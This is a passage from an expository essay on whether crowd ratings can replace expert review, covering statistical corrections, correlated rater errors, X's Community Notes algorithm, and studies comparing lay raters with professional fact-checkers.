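Each member's work grows 16-fold if the tolerated error is halved and eightfold if the reliable share is halved. Even in the easiest case in the table, each member would have to give ten times as many ratings as the forum has answers. A large platform could manage the expert's workload, but it exceeds what three doctors can read in a month.

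Steinhardt and colleagues show that the expert's workload is already close to the minimum. They doubt that the members' workload is the lowest possible, and suggest that a better analysis might reduce it to something like ln(1/α) / (ε² × the smaller of α and β), which would replace the 800,000 ratings in the second row of the table with about 700. The theorem also requires random assignment, whereas forum members choose what they read. The forum therefore couldn't use the procedure as it stands, and the result is best read as a proof that expert work need not grow with the number of items.

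Later work shows that a smaller share of reliable raters can be enough if there are many more raters. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) considers yes/no items and raters who each judge r random items. If each reliable rater errs with probability p, a constant number of expert labels is enough to recover nearly all the true values whenever the reliable share exceeds 1 / (2 − 2p)^r. If everyone judges ten items and reliable raters make no errors, only slightly more than one rater in 1,024 has to be reliable. But the number of raters has to be around m^r, where m is the number of items. For 5,000 items and ten judgments each, that is about 10³⁷ people. With two judgments each, it is 25 million, and more than a quarter of them must be reliable.

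*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) covers the related task of learning a general rule for classifying items. Its method works even if, say, 80% of the raters are adversaries. It needs a constant number of expert labels, and only a constant multiple of the labels that would be needed from the crowd if every label were correct.

### Correcting a lay average

When the forum only needs an average, such as the mean quality of this month's answers, a small sample of expert ratings can correct the members' ratings without any information about which members are reliable.

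Suppose the members' scores average 3.9 over all 5,000 answers. On 300 answers picked at random, the doctors average 3.1 and the members 4.0, so the mean expert-minus-lay difference is −0.9. Adding that to 3.9 gives a corrected average of 3.0. The doctors' scores alone would have given 3.1, but the members' scores show that the 300 answers were slightly better than usual. The correction measures how far the members' scores are from the doctors', so it removes any error that the members share, whatever its cause.

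The corrected figure can also be written as

doctors' mean on the sample + b × (members' mean on all answers − members' mean on the sample)

with b = 1. That is often too large an adjustment. The best b is the slope of the line that predicts the doctors' scores from the members' scores. If the two sets of scores correlate at r, the line accounts for a share r² of the variance in the doctors' scores and leaves 1 − r² unexplained. When the members have rated far more answers than the doctors, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the unexplained part. The variance of the estimate is then (1 − r²)/n times the variance of the doctors' scores, exactly what n/(1 − r²) expert ratings would give by themselves.

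The next table shows how many expert ratings a sample of 300 is worth after each adjustment, assuming the doctors' and members' scores are equally spread out.

| Correlation r | Adding the mean difference (b = 1) | Best linear adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 156 | 300 |
| 0.66 | 441 | 532 |
| 0.90 | 1,500 | 1,579 |

In their second trial, the Wikipedia raters reached a correlation of 0.66 with administrators. At that correlation, the best adjustment makes the sample worth 1.8 times its size, and at 0.9 it makes the sample worth 5.3 times its size. At 0.04, roughly the correlation between the crowd and the experts on news summaries, the adjustment gains almost nothing. Adding the mean difference would then make the estimate less precise, because the members' scores add their own scatter to the doctors'. With equal spreads, that method helps only when the correlation is above 0.5.

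In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) proved that no unbiased method can beat the best linear adjustment in the worst case. They used automatic scores to reduce the number of paid lay ratings needed, but the same arithmetic applies to using lay ratings to reduce the number of expert reviews. On machine-written summaries and answers to questions, the adjustment reduced the cost of evaluation by only 7% to 13%. For one question-answering system, the automatic scores had a correlation of 0.31 with the human ratings across answers, which limits the possible saving to about 10%. The same scores ranked whole systems well, so lay ratings that identify the better system may still save little expert time.

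Noise in the expert ratings used as the standard also limits the gain. If single expert ratings have a consistency of 0.2, nothing can correlate with them above 0.45, and a sample can't be worth more than 1.25 times its size. Chaganty and colleagues got steadier ratings by asking people to edit a summary until it read well and measuring how much they changed, instead of asking them to score it from 1 to 3. This cut the variance due to raters to about a third, although each judgment cost 40 cents instead of 15.

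*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) shows how well the correction can work on a real total. It estimates how much private grant money went to American universities for research over five years, based on the purposes that donors gave on their tax forms. Three language models and a set of rules each labelled all 121,070 different descriptions. Eight ways of predicting the labels gave totals from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. After correction with a sample of 651 descriptions that people had read, the eight totals agreed to within $0.4 billion. However, choosing a different person's readings as the standard moved the total by up to $3.9 billion, so the correction can only be as sound as the human readings it uses.

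The answers the doctors read need to be chosen at random. If the doctors mostly read answers that somebody had complained about, the difference of −0.9 would describe those answers and might be quite wrong for the others.

### Sending split votes to the doctors

For individual answers, the forum can accept the members' verdict where they agree and send the rest to the doctors. In the TikTok study, this would have settled 11 of the 14 disagreements between the crowd and the expert, with the expert reading only about a third of the comments.

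Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, turn this rule into a procedure with a guarantee. The initial labels can come from an AI model or a crowd, and each needs an uncertainty score. The forum could use the share of members who voted against the majority. It would first have the doctors judge a random sample of answers. For each possible cutoff, it would use the sample to estimate what share of all answers would get a wrong verdict if the members decided every answer with disagreement at or below that cutoff. It would add a margin for sampling error, find the lowest cutoff at which the result exceeds a chosen limit such as 5%, and send every answer at or above that cutoff to the doctors. With 95% confidence, no more than 5% of the final verdicts will then differ from the doctors'.

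The guarantee holds even if disagreement is a poor sign of error, but the forum would have to send more answers to the doctors, perhaps many more than 300. Candès and colleagues describe the extreme case of a source that is confident but always wrong about one group of items, and unsure but always right about another. The experts would then have to label the whole second group, although its labels were already correct.

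A site can also identify likely disputes before anyone rules on a case. *Venire* (2024) presents a system for online communities in which a model predicts how contentious each case will be and recommends some for review by a panel of moderators. The moderators who tried it also saw it as a way to train newcomers, who could handle straightforward cases with more confidence and avoid making controversial rulings alone.

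If the aim is to estimate a total or an average, experts should concentrate on items that are both important and hard to predict. Koomullil simulated this by giving each grant description a chance of review in proportion to the money it represented and the model's likely error. With 100 human readings, the typical error in the total was 42% lower than when the chances depended on money alone. But the approach did worse than using money alone when the estimates of the model's error were wrong. Giving every description a minimum chance of review reduced this disadvantage but did not eliminate it.

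### Auditing unanimous votes

Unanimous verdicts need some checking too, because raters can all make the same mistake. In Koomullil's sample, all three language models differed from the human reading on 3.8% of the descriptions, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors were independent. A rule that sends only disputed items to experts will miss many of these shared errors.

Suppose the doctors audit 300 randomly chosen unanimous verdicts, without seeing the votes, and agree with all of them. If the true error rate were p, the chance of full agreement would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the forum can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. When the doctors agree with every verdict they audit, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of audits.

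| Audits with no errors | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. The limit hardly depends on how many verdicts the sample represents, so the same 300 audits would work for 4,000 unanimous verdicts or 4 million. But a 1% error rate means 40 wrong verdicts out of 4,000 and 40,000 out of 4 million. If the forum's doctors use half of their 300 readings on disputed answers, finding no errors in the other 150 gives a limit of 2%.

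Audits can also give raters a reason to be careful, but for that purpose the number of audits has to grow with the number of raters. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) analyses raters who make an effort only if a supervisor might catch their mistakes and penalise them. Each rater's chance of being checked has to stay above some level. If that level is 5%, the supervisor has to check 50 people in a crowd of 1,000 and 5,000 in a crowd of 100,000.

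They propose a hierarchy instead. The supervisor checks a few raters at the top, and each rater shares one item with every rater directly below, so that their answers can be compared. With ten people under each checker, five levels cover more than 111,000 raters, while the supervisor checks only ten. The scheme needs tasks that the checkers can verify and enough competent raters at every level. It would be better suited to checking whether an answer cites a source than to judging whether a treatment is safe.

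### A good average and a bad answer

The doctors' sample can make the forum's average very accurate and still leave predictions for individual answers rough. Suppose the doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and correlate with the members' scores at 0.66. With 300 scores from doctors, the corrected average will typically be off by about 0.04 points, and the prediction for a single answer by √(1 − 0.66²), or 0.75 points. More scores from doctors would shrink the first error but not the second, because the members' scores don't contain the missing information.

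Limits on the overall error rate leave the same gap. If 100 of the 5,000 answers omit a dangerous drug interaction, the members could wrongly approve all 100 and the forum could still meet a 5% limit, which allows 250 errors. An audit of 300 random verdicts that finds no errors is only slightly more reassuring, because it would include only about six of the dangerous answers. With no errors among those six, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of dangerous answers the members miss would be 39%.

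Colluders who rate 99% of answers honestly and promote their own product on the rest will look reliable in nearly every expert check. Meister and Valiant give an example in which the ratings are consistent with any small group of items being bad, so guaranteeing a correct verdict on every item takes a number of expert labels that grows in proportion to the number of items.

The forum can narrow the gap by sampling answers by risk. It could audit answers that name a drug separately, so that 300 readings cover far more than six dangerous answers. If a single mistake could seriously hurt someone, as with advice on combining blood thinners with other medicines, a doctor would have to read every such answer, however the members had voted.

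## Whether agreement among raters shows that they are right

If ten forum members approve an answer and nobody objects, their agreement is good evidence that the answer is sound, provided each of them judged it separately. If they all relied on the same popular website, their approval is worth about as much as one vote. Averaging ratings and inferring weights both treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, so both can go badly wrong when raters share a source of error. Defenders of expert review doubt that votes alone can reveal such errors.

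### How many independent raters a crowd is worth

Suppose each rater's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of c. The sum of k errors then contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of cσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error:

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)c) / k

If n raters made unrelated errors, the variance of their average error would be σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent raters:

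n = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

With a correlation of c = 0.2 between raters, 25 raters are worth 25/(1 + 24 × 0.2), or about 4.3, independent raters. As the crowd grows, this number approaches 1/c, so no crowd with that correlation is worth more than five independent raters.

| Number of raters | c = 0.05 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
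| 25 | 11.4 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

Agreement between raters does not reveal c, because raters can agree by sharing errors as well as by seeing the same quality. Suppose true quality accounts for 0.20 of the variance in single ratings, errors that all raters share for 0.16, and individual errors for 0.64. Then c, the shared fraction of the error variance, is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.64), or 0.2. Two raters' scores correlate at 0.36, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of 25 raters a consistency of 0.93. That average correlates with true quality at 0.72, not the 0.97 one would expect from treating consistency as accuracy. Adding more raters could raise the correlation only to 0.75.

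Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated the effective number for people judging how pairs of sentences relate, using three datasets with 100 human labels per item. Panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, which implies a c of about 0.08 to 0.16. These effective numbers are probably too high, because Kohli treated the majority label of the 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most of them made would not count as an error.

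In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) compared crowd ratings with known answers. They asked 376 people for the probability that each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was true. Individual ratings fell on the right side of 50% about 62% of the time. If those people erred independently and all claims were equally hard, a majority of 101 would be right 99% of the time. The actual majority was right about 70% of the time with ten or more ratings per claim. Most people leaned the wrong way on roughly three claims in ten, and adding more raters would not have corrected those errors.

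Shared errors also distort estimates of how likely the combined verdict is to be right. When Stinson and colleagues added up the raters' log-odds, as if each person had separate evidence, they got probabilities far too close to 0 or 1. Averaging the log-odds, as if everyone had the same evidence, gave probabilities that were not extreme enough. The right adjustment was between the two, and they needed up to 100 claims with known answers to find it.

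### Two weak raters with the same cue

Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. When their errors were independent, their agreement rates were enough to recover those figures. Suppose instead that Ben and Carl both tend to call an answer safe when it is long and cites a study. Each is still right 60% of the time and agrees with Ana on 58% of answers. But they now agree with each other on 90.5% of answers instead of 52%, which raises the average product of their labels from 0.04 to 0.81.

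The same calculation now gives

a² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.81 = 0.032, so a = 0.18

b² = 0.16 × 0.81 / 0.16 = 0.81, so b = 0.9

The estimated accuracy is therefore about 59% for Ana and 95% each for Ben and Carl. This gives Ben and Carl log-odds weights of 2.94 each, and Ana a weight of 0.36. When Ben and Carl call an answer safe and Ana calls it unsafe, the weighted vote gives a 99.6% chance that the answer is safe, although the real chance is about 15%.

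More answers would only make the wrong estimates more precise. On another forum, Ana might really be right 59% of the time and Ben and Carl 95%, with all three erring independently. If half the answers there are safe and mistakes are equally common on both labels, every combination of the three votes would be exactly as common as on the real forum, so no one could tell from the votes which forum they came from.

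Adding a fourth rater, Dana, does not resolve this. She is right 60% of the time and errs independently of everyone, so she agrees with Ana on 58% of answers and with Ben and Carl on 52% each. Four raters who all erred independently could not produce these six agreement rates, so the forum can now tell that two people share a cue. But the votes fit two explanations equally well. Either Ben and Carl share the cue, or they are both excellent and Ana and Dana share it. Doctors' verdicts on 20 answers would show which is true, since Ana would match about 18 of them and Ben about 12.

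Kohli found a milder version of this failure among nine AI judges, whose correlation of 0.39 made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. A plain majority matched the human label on 72.0% of items, and Dawid-Skene on 70.7%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on items with known labels raised the match to only 72.2%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9% of those.

Stinson and colleagues, however, had much better results with people. Once each claim had 50 ratings, a relative of Dawid-Skene adapted to probability ratings reached about 83% accuracy without any known answers, compared with 70% for a majority vote. Most people were right on most of the claims, so the method could use those claims to identify knowledgeable raters and give them enough weight to overrule the majority on the others. Inferred weights can therefore correct occasional shared errors, but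 they fail when most items contain the same misleading cue, because the raters who follow it then look the most reliable.

### Two consistent panels that disagreed

The crowdworkers who rated news summaries for *SummEval* (Fabbri et al., 2021) agreed with one another but not with experts. The average ratings from its five crowdworkers and three experts had a correlation close to zero. Fabbri and colleagues then relied on the experts' ratings, citing possible quality problems with the crowd's.

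Narayanan's reanalysis (November 2026) tests whether the crowd's ratings were just noisy. For coherence, the experts' averages had a consistency of 0.79 and the crowd's 0.83. If both panels had been measuring the same thing, their averages should have correlated at about √(0.79 × 0.83), or 0.81. The actual correlation was 0.04, which is far too low for random noise to explain.

The crowdworkers tended to score the four qualities more alike than the experts did, so they may have formed one overall impression of each summary and repeated it under all four headings. But they did not share the experts' overall impression, since the two groups' overall scores correlated at only 0.07. They were not rewarding length either, since its correlation with their scores was at most 0.09.

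*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* gives the agreement between the crowd and the experts on fluency as −0.39, on a measure where 0 is the level expected by chance. The correlation between their fluency ratings was about 0.05, so the negative figure probably comes mostly from the two panels using different parts of the scale rather than from opposite judgments.

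Only the experts had a second round, in which they could see one another's scores. On the usual scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, the crowd's agreement was 0.49, while the experts' rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. Anyone choosing a panel by agreement would have picked the crowd after one round and the experts after two. The experts' agreement could have risen because discussion corrected oversights or because it led them to defer to one another.

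The crowdworkers were native English speakers who had passed a screening and earned an average of $12 an hour, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation, and Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. The result also comes from only one of the 13 public collections that Narayanan examined. The others didn't allow an item-by-item comparison, mostly because they don't release separate ratings from two panels, so nobody knows how often consistent crowds differ this much from experts.

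### Answers that are more popular than people predict

Some methods try to correct shared errors without experts by using more information than the votes. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give the same answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted, even if most people voted against it.

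One of the questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect many others to get it wrong. The share of people who answer "no" is therefore higher than the average prediction of that share.

This works if people know how the vote would split under each possible answer but aren't certain which answer is right. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of the forum would say yes to "Do antibiotics cure colds?" if antibiotics did cure colds, and 65% would if they didn't. Each person's prediction of the "yes" vote then falls somewhere between 65% and 90%, and so does the average. The actual "yes" vote is 90%, above the average prediction, if antibiotics do cure colds, and 65%, below it, if they don't.

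In this example, members who say yes might predict an 80% "yes" vote, and those who say no might predict 71%. With 65% saying yes, the average prediction is about 77%. The actual "yes" vote is 12 points lower than predicted, so the method picks "no" even though most members voted "yes".

In Prelec, Seung and McCoy's tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. It works only if some people know the right answer, or at least have better evidence, and realise that others don't. People must also have roughly the same idea of how the vote would go in each case.

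If nobody notices that an answer omits a dangerous drug interaction, 95% of members may approve it and predict that 95% will. Because the vote matches the prediction, the method doesn't catch the error. It would also have been little help with the news summaries if none of the crowdworkers knew what the experts were looking for.

A misinformed minority can also win if its members think they know something that other people don't. Suppose 15% of a forum's members believe a safe vaccine is dangerous and expect 10% of the forum to agree, while everyone else expects 5%. The average prediction is about 6%, so "dangerous" is surprisingly popular at 15% and wins. These predictions break the method's assumptions, but the forum couldn't tell without already knowing the right answer.

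### How Community Notes looks for agreement across viewpoints

The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses another remedy on a very large scale in its Community Notes programme. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (Saeed, Traub and colleagues, 2022) reports that an early version gave more weight to raters who had matched the final outcome on other notes, a rule that would favour Ben and Carl. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the platform replaced majority rule on 28 February 2022 with a model based on agreement between raters who usually disagree.

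The model codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is the rater's generosity. The viewpoint scores f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single line, which mostly corresponds to left and right in politics. The model has no data on anyone's politics, so it infers these positions from who rates the same notes alike. The product f_u × f_n is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness apart from viewpoint.

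Suppose 80% of raters are at +1 on the line, 20% are at −1, and all have a usual rating (μ + i_u) of 0.2. A partisan note gets an average of 0.9 from the larger side and 0.1 from the smaller side, while another note gets 0.7 from both. The partisan note has the higher plain average, 0.74 to 0.70. Leaving aside the penalties described below, the model fits the partisan note's ratings with i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.4, and the other note's with i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0. X normally requires an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions, so only the note that both sides liked would qualify.

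These values minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors and a penalty on large values. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the penalty as 0.15 for μ, i_u and i_n but only 0.03 for the viewpoint scores. The model therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible, and a note's helpfulness score reflects only what viewpoint leaves unexplained.

The penalty on i_n has about the same effect as adding nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. For i_n to reach 0.40 with k real ratings, their average must be about 0.40 × (1 + 9/k) after subtracting what generosity and viewpoint explain. That is 0.76 for ten ratings and 0.47 for 50. The penalty protects against a few early enthusiasts, but it also holds back good notes that few people rate.

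### Accuracy and coverage of Community Notes

The published notes seem to be mostly accurate on at least one medical subject, COVID-19 vaccines. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports on a review of 205 randomly chosen notes about the vaccines, from the year after December 2022. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 98% of the notes accurate, according to Laprevotte.

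Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, report a less favourable result for health notes in general, including those on diets and supplements. They used AI judges to check whether each note cited relevant evidence, represented it correctly, and was helpful. Of the notes raters had found helpful, 73% passed all three checks. The rest were not necessarily false, since a note could fail for being unhelpful and the AI judges could be wrong. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. If so, agreement across political lines offers little protection against this mistake, because people on both sides like fluent writing.

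AI-written notes make this possibility more important. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that 18.0% of them reached "helpful" status between September 2025 and March 2026, more than double the rate for notes by people. The AI notes may have been better or just better written, and publication rates can't show which.

The more obvious weakness is that most proposed notes are never published. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of them, on average 26 hours after the post, and that Meta publishes about 6% in its version. In Wu and colleagues' data, 87.9% of health notes never got enough ratings for a verdict.

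Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined 29,294 posts that users had asked X's AI assistant to verify in early 2026. Only 15.6% of the posts had received a note, and 3.3% had one on display. The assistant judged about half of the posts it gave a verdict on to be true, so not every post needed a correction. Contributors had also written 2,981 notes confirming that posts in the sample were true, but the rules don't allow such notes to be displayed under posts.

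Studies limited to false posts also find that notes cover few of them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that X had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the 2026 midterm elections (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). On Instagram, notes covered 3% of the posts that one fact-checking website had debunked (Mantzarlis, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, 2026).

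X could publish more notes if it required fewer ratings. Laprevotte found that, of 529,847 notes that met all the main conditions except the helpfulness threshold, about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes X has already published. In a simulation on past data, this rule added 35,945 notes, and raters sampled from the population liked them about as much as the notes that only X's own rule published. This is good evidence that the extra notes are as popular as the existing ones, but weaker evidence that they are as accurate, because a fresh sample of lay raters may well share the original raters' errors.

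### Errors that both sides share

The model assumes that the errors worth removing divide raters along its one line. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that X uses only one line to avoid overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the data. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line, largely unrelated to left and right. They interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding it improved predictions of ratings left out of the fitting, while adding a third line helped little.

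Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division over institutions and 11.7% of those that caused the most. A model with one line treats division over institutions mainly as a sign that the note is less helpful. Some of these notes may really be worse, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish them. A second line would show who supports a note and who opposes it, but someone would still have to decide whether agreement across that divide should count.

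Rewarding raters for agreement can also lead them to make the same errors. In September 2022, the platform began scoring raters on how often they matched a note's final status, and it required new contributors to reach a minimum score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and shared viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

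Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as raters anticipating the majority's verdict. Some raters may instead have started judging notes more on their merits, and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 could have changed who took part and how. Existing raters changed more than newcomers, which is evidence that the new rule had an effect. If raters were guessing the outcome, they would have agreed more often, but their combined ratings would have carried only as much information as those of a smaller number of independent raters.

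One proposal gives more weight to raters whose ratings stay close to what a model predicts for them, even if they often disagree with the majority. This removes the reward for conformity, and it predicted unseen ratings better than X's method. But predictable raters can still be wrong, so predicting ratings better doesn't show that the method judges the facts better.

No version of the model can remove an error that raters on every side make. If they all overrate a note by the same amount, that amount becomes part of i_n, just like real helpfulness. On the medical forum, the model could separate members who trust conventional medicine from those who don't, and favour answers that both groups find useful. But a clear and friendly answer that omits a warning about blood thinners would score highly with both groups if neither noticed the omission.

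## How good the expert standard is, and the case of fact-checking

In most of the comparisons so far, the forum's members counted as wrong whenever they differed from its doctors. But doctors also differ from one another, so some of the members' apparent errors may be the doctors' errors. How many of them are the doctors' depends on how closely the experts agree and on how a study sets its benchmark when they disagree.

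Both issues arise in fact-checking news stories. In 2021 two teams compared lay raters with professional fact-checkers and reached opposite conclusions, and a third team had lay raters judge articles from both studies. Fact-checking also has too few experts, and the shortage is growing. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) shows a net loss of 23 fact-checking projects in 2025.

### Headlines from Facebook

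In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) chose 207 articles that made a factual claim in the headline or opening sentence. They drew these from articles that Facebook's software had flagged as widely shared, likely to be misleading, or about civic or health topics. Three freelance fact-checkers read each article in full and researched its main claim. The 1,128 lay raters, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw only the headline and opening sentence and spent an average of 36 seconds per article. Half of the lay raters also saw which website had published each article.

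Everyone answered the same seven questions, including whether the event had happened and whether the article was unbiased, on seven-point scales. Allen and colleagues averaged the answers into one score. They then drew crowds of different sizes, each with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

The three fact-checkers' scores correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. Ratings from a crowd of eight who had seen the source correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower. With 22 raters, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher. Allen and colleagues concluded that a small, politically balanced crowd can match fact-checkers, at a cost of about 90 cents an article for ten raters.

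The crowd did best where the fact-checkers agreed. Each of the three fact-checkers labelled every article true, misleading, false or not sure, and they all chose the same label for 102 of the 207 articles. Given one true article and one that was not, a crowd of 26 scored the true one higher at least 90% of the time when the fact-checkers were unanimous, and 74% to 78% of the time when they were split. When Allen and colleagues used the crowd's scores to sort articles into true and not true, the result matched the fact-checkers' most common label on 82.6% of unanimous articles and 74.2% of split ones. Split articles may be harder to judge, but their labels are also less trustworthy, so even a rater who always knew the truth would appear to make more mistakes on them.

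Democrats, people who knew more about politics and people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking all agreed with the fact-checkers more than other raters did. Keeping only the better half on any of these traits roughly halved the crowd size needed to reach 0.62, but did not significantly improve a crowd of 26.

The formula that fitted the headline ratings in Snow and colleagues' study explains how selecting better raters can save money without making a large crowd more accurate. As a crowd grows, its correlation with the experts approaches r₁/√R, where r₁ is one rater's correlation with the experts and R is single-rater consistency. If the better raters differ only in making smaller random errors, r₁ and √R rise in the same proportion and the limit does not change. To raise the limit, the forum would have to find raters who are free of the error that the others share.

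### What one more fact-checker would have scored

Comparing 0.66 with 0.62 overstates how well the crowd did. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but they compared each fact-checker with one other fact-checker. An average of three verdicts is less noisy than a single verdict, so any sensible set of ratings will correlate more highly with the average.

A fair test would compare a fourth fact-checker with the same average. Put all the scores on a common scale with variance 1, and suppose that any two fact-checkers correlate at ρ. The fourth fact-checker's covariance with the average of the other three is then ρ, and the variance of that average is (1 + 2ρ)/3. The expected correlation is

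ρ / √((1 + 2ρ)/3) = 0.62 / √0.747 = 0.72

The crowd's correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average falls short of this. The same arithmetic can convert that figure into a correlation with individual fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues plotted the crowd against single fact-checkers in a supplementary figure, and their main results imply a correlation of 0.66 × √0.747, or 0.57, compared with the 0.62 that fact-checkers reached with one another.

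The results for real experts are close to the calculated figure. Four professional journalists researched the same articles, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.67. Their average correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.81. These two correlations imply that a single journalist's scores would correlate with the fact-checkers' average at about 0.70.

The shortfall is small and fairly uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the crowd of 22 runs from 0.61 to 0.71. The benchmark is also uncertain because it rests on only three fact-checkers. The correlations between pairs of them ranged from 0.53 to 0.81 with a mean of 0.62, so the remaining pair must also have been near 0.53. Two of the fact-checkers therefore agreed closely, and the third differed from both. A fourth whose ratings correlated at only about 0.53 with those of each panel member would have scored about 0.61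 against the panel. The crowd probably did a little worse than a typical fact-checker and a little better than one who differed from the others that much, which is still impressive for people who had read two sentences.

### Stories less than three days old

Godel and colleagues gave lay raters a harder job. An automatic rule selected the most popular recent articles from low-quality news sites that leaned left, leaned right or had no clear leaning. About 90 Americans and six professional fact-checkers judged each of 135 articles within 72 hours of publication, usually before anyone had published a correction.

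*A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021), by team members Zeve Sanderson and Joshua Tucker, reports the detailed results. A single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others on 72.8% of articles. Crowds judging by their own most common verdict stayed below 63%, whether or not they were politically balanced, and crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. Most of the machine-learning methods trained on lay ratings did no better. Two reached 68%, one using 25 ordinary people and the other using ten with high political knowledge, compared with the fact-checkers' benchmark of 69.4% for that set of articles.

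The gap of about ten points for simple voting is large, but the 1.4-point gap between the two best models and a fact-checker could be due to chance. Chance alone moves a percentage measured on 135 articles by about four points. However, those models were the best of several, so luck probably raised their scores somewhat.

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 207 flagged by Facebook, from mainstream and low-quality sites | 135 popular ones, all from low-quality sites |
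| Age when rated | Often months or years | Under 72 hours |
| What lay raters saw | Headline and opening sentence | Whole article |
| Measure of success | Correlation with the fact-checkers' average score | Match with the fact-checkers' most common verdict |
| Benchmark | One fact-checker against another | One fact-checker against the most common verdict of the others |
| Politically knowledgeable raters | Smaller crowd needed, no significant gain at 26 | Best results, by a small margin |

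Sanderson and Tucker attribute the disagreement mainly to the first three rows. In unpublished work, their team had found that people were much better at judging articles from mainstream sites than from low-quality ones. The truth about an old story is also often well known by the time a rater sees it. And people may judge a headline differently from the full article, although it is not obvious that seeing only the headline should make them more accurate.

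The difference in the benchmark row probably matters too. If Allen and colleagues had compared each fact-checker with the average of the other two, the expected correlation would have been 0.69, and their crowd would have fallen short of it too. The two sets of results therefore differ less than the conclusions drawn from them.

Allen and colleagues wanted crowd ratings to work alongside software and professionals, and suggested using the ratings to show doubtful articles to fewer people rather than to declare articles true or false. Godel's team called crowds one possible tool among many. Sanderson and Tucker thought their own benchmark was too low, because the fact-checkers had only searched the internet, while in their usual work they might telephone the original sources.

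### The same articles, with and without research

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues collected new ratings of 368 articles from Allen and colleagues' set and the first round of Godel and colleagues' collection. Godel and colleagues' articles included mainstream stories that they had left out of their own analysis. Even the newest articles were several weeks old when the new ratings were collected. Each article received 54 lay ratings of how misleading it was, 18 each from liberals, moderates and conservatives.

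One group of raters opened the article and judged it. A second group had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found before judging. A third group looked at links that the second had submitted. The experts, the same four journalists who had rated Allen and colleagues' articles, also had to search for evidence.

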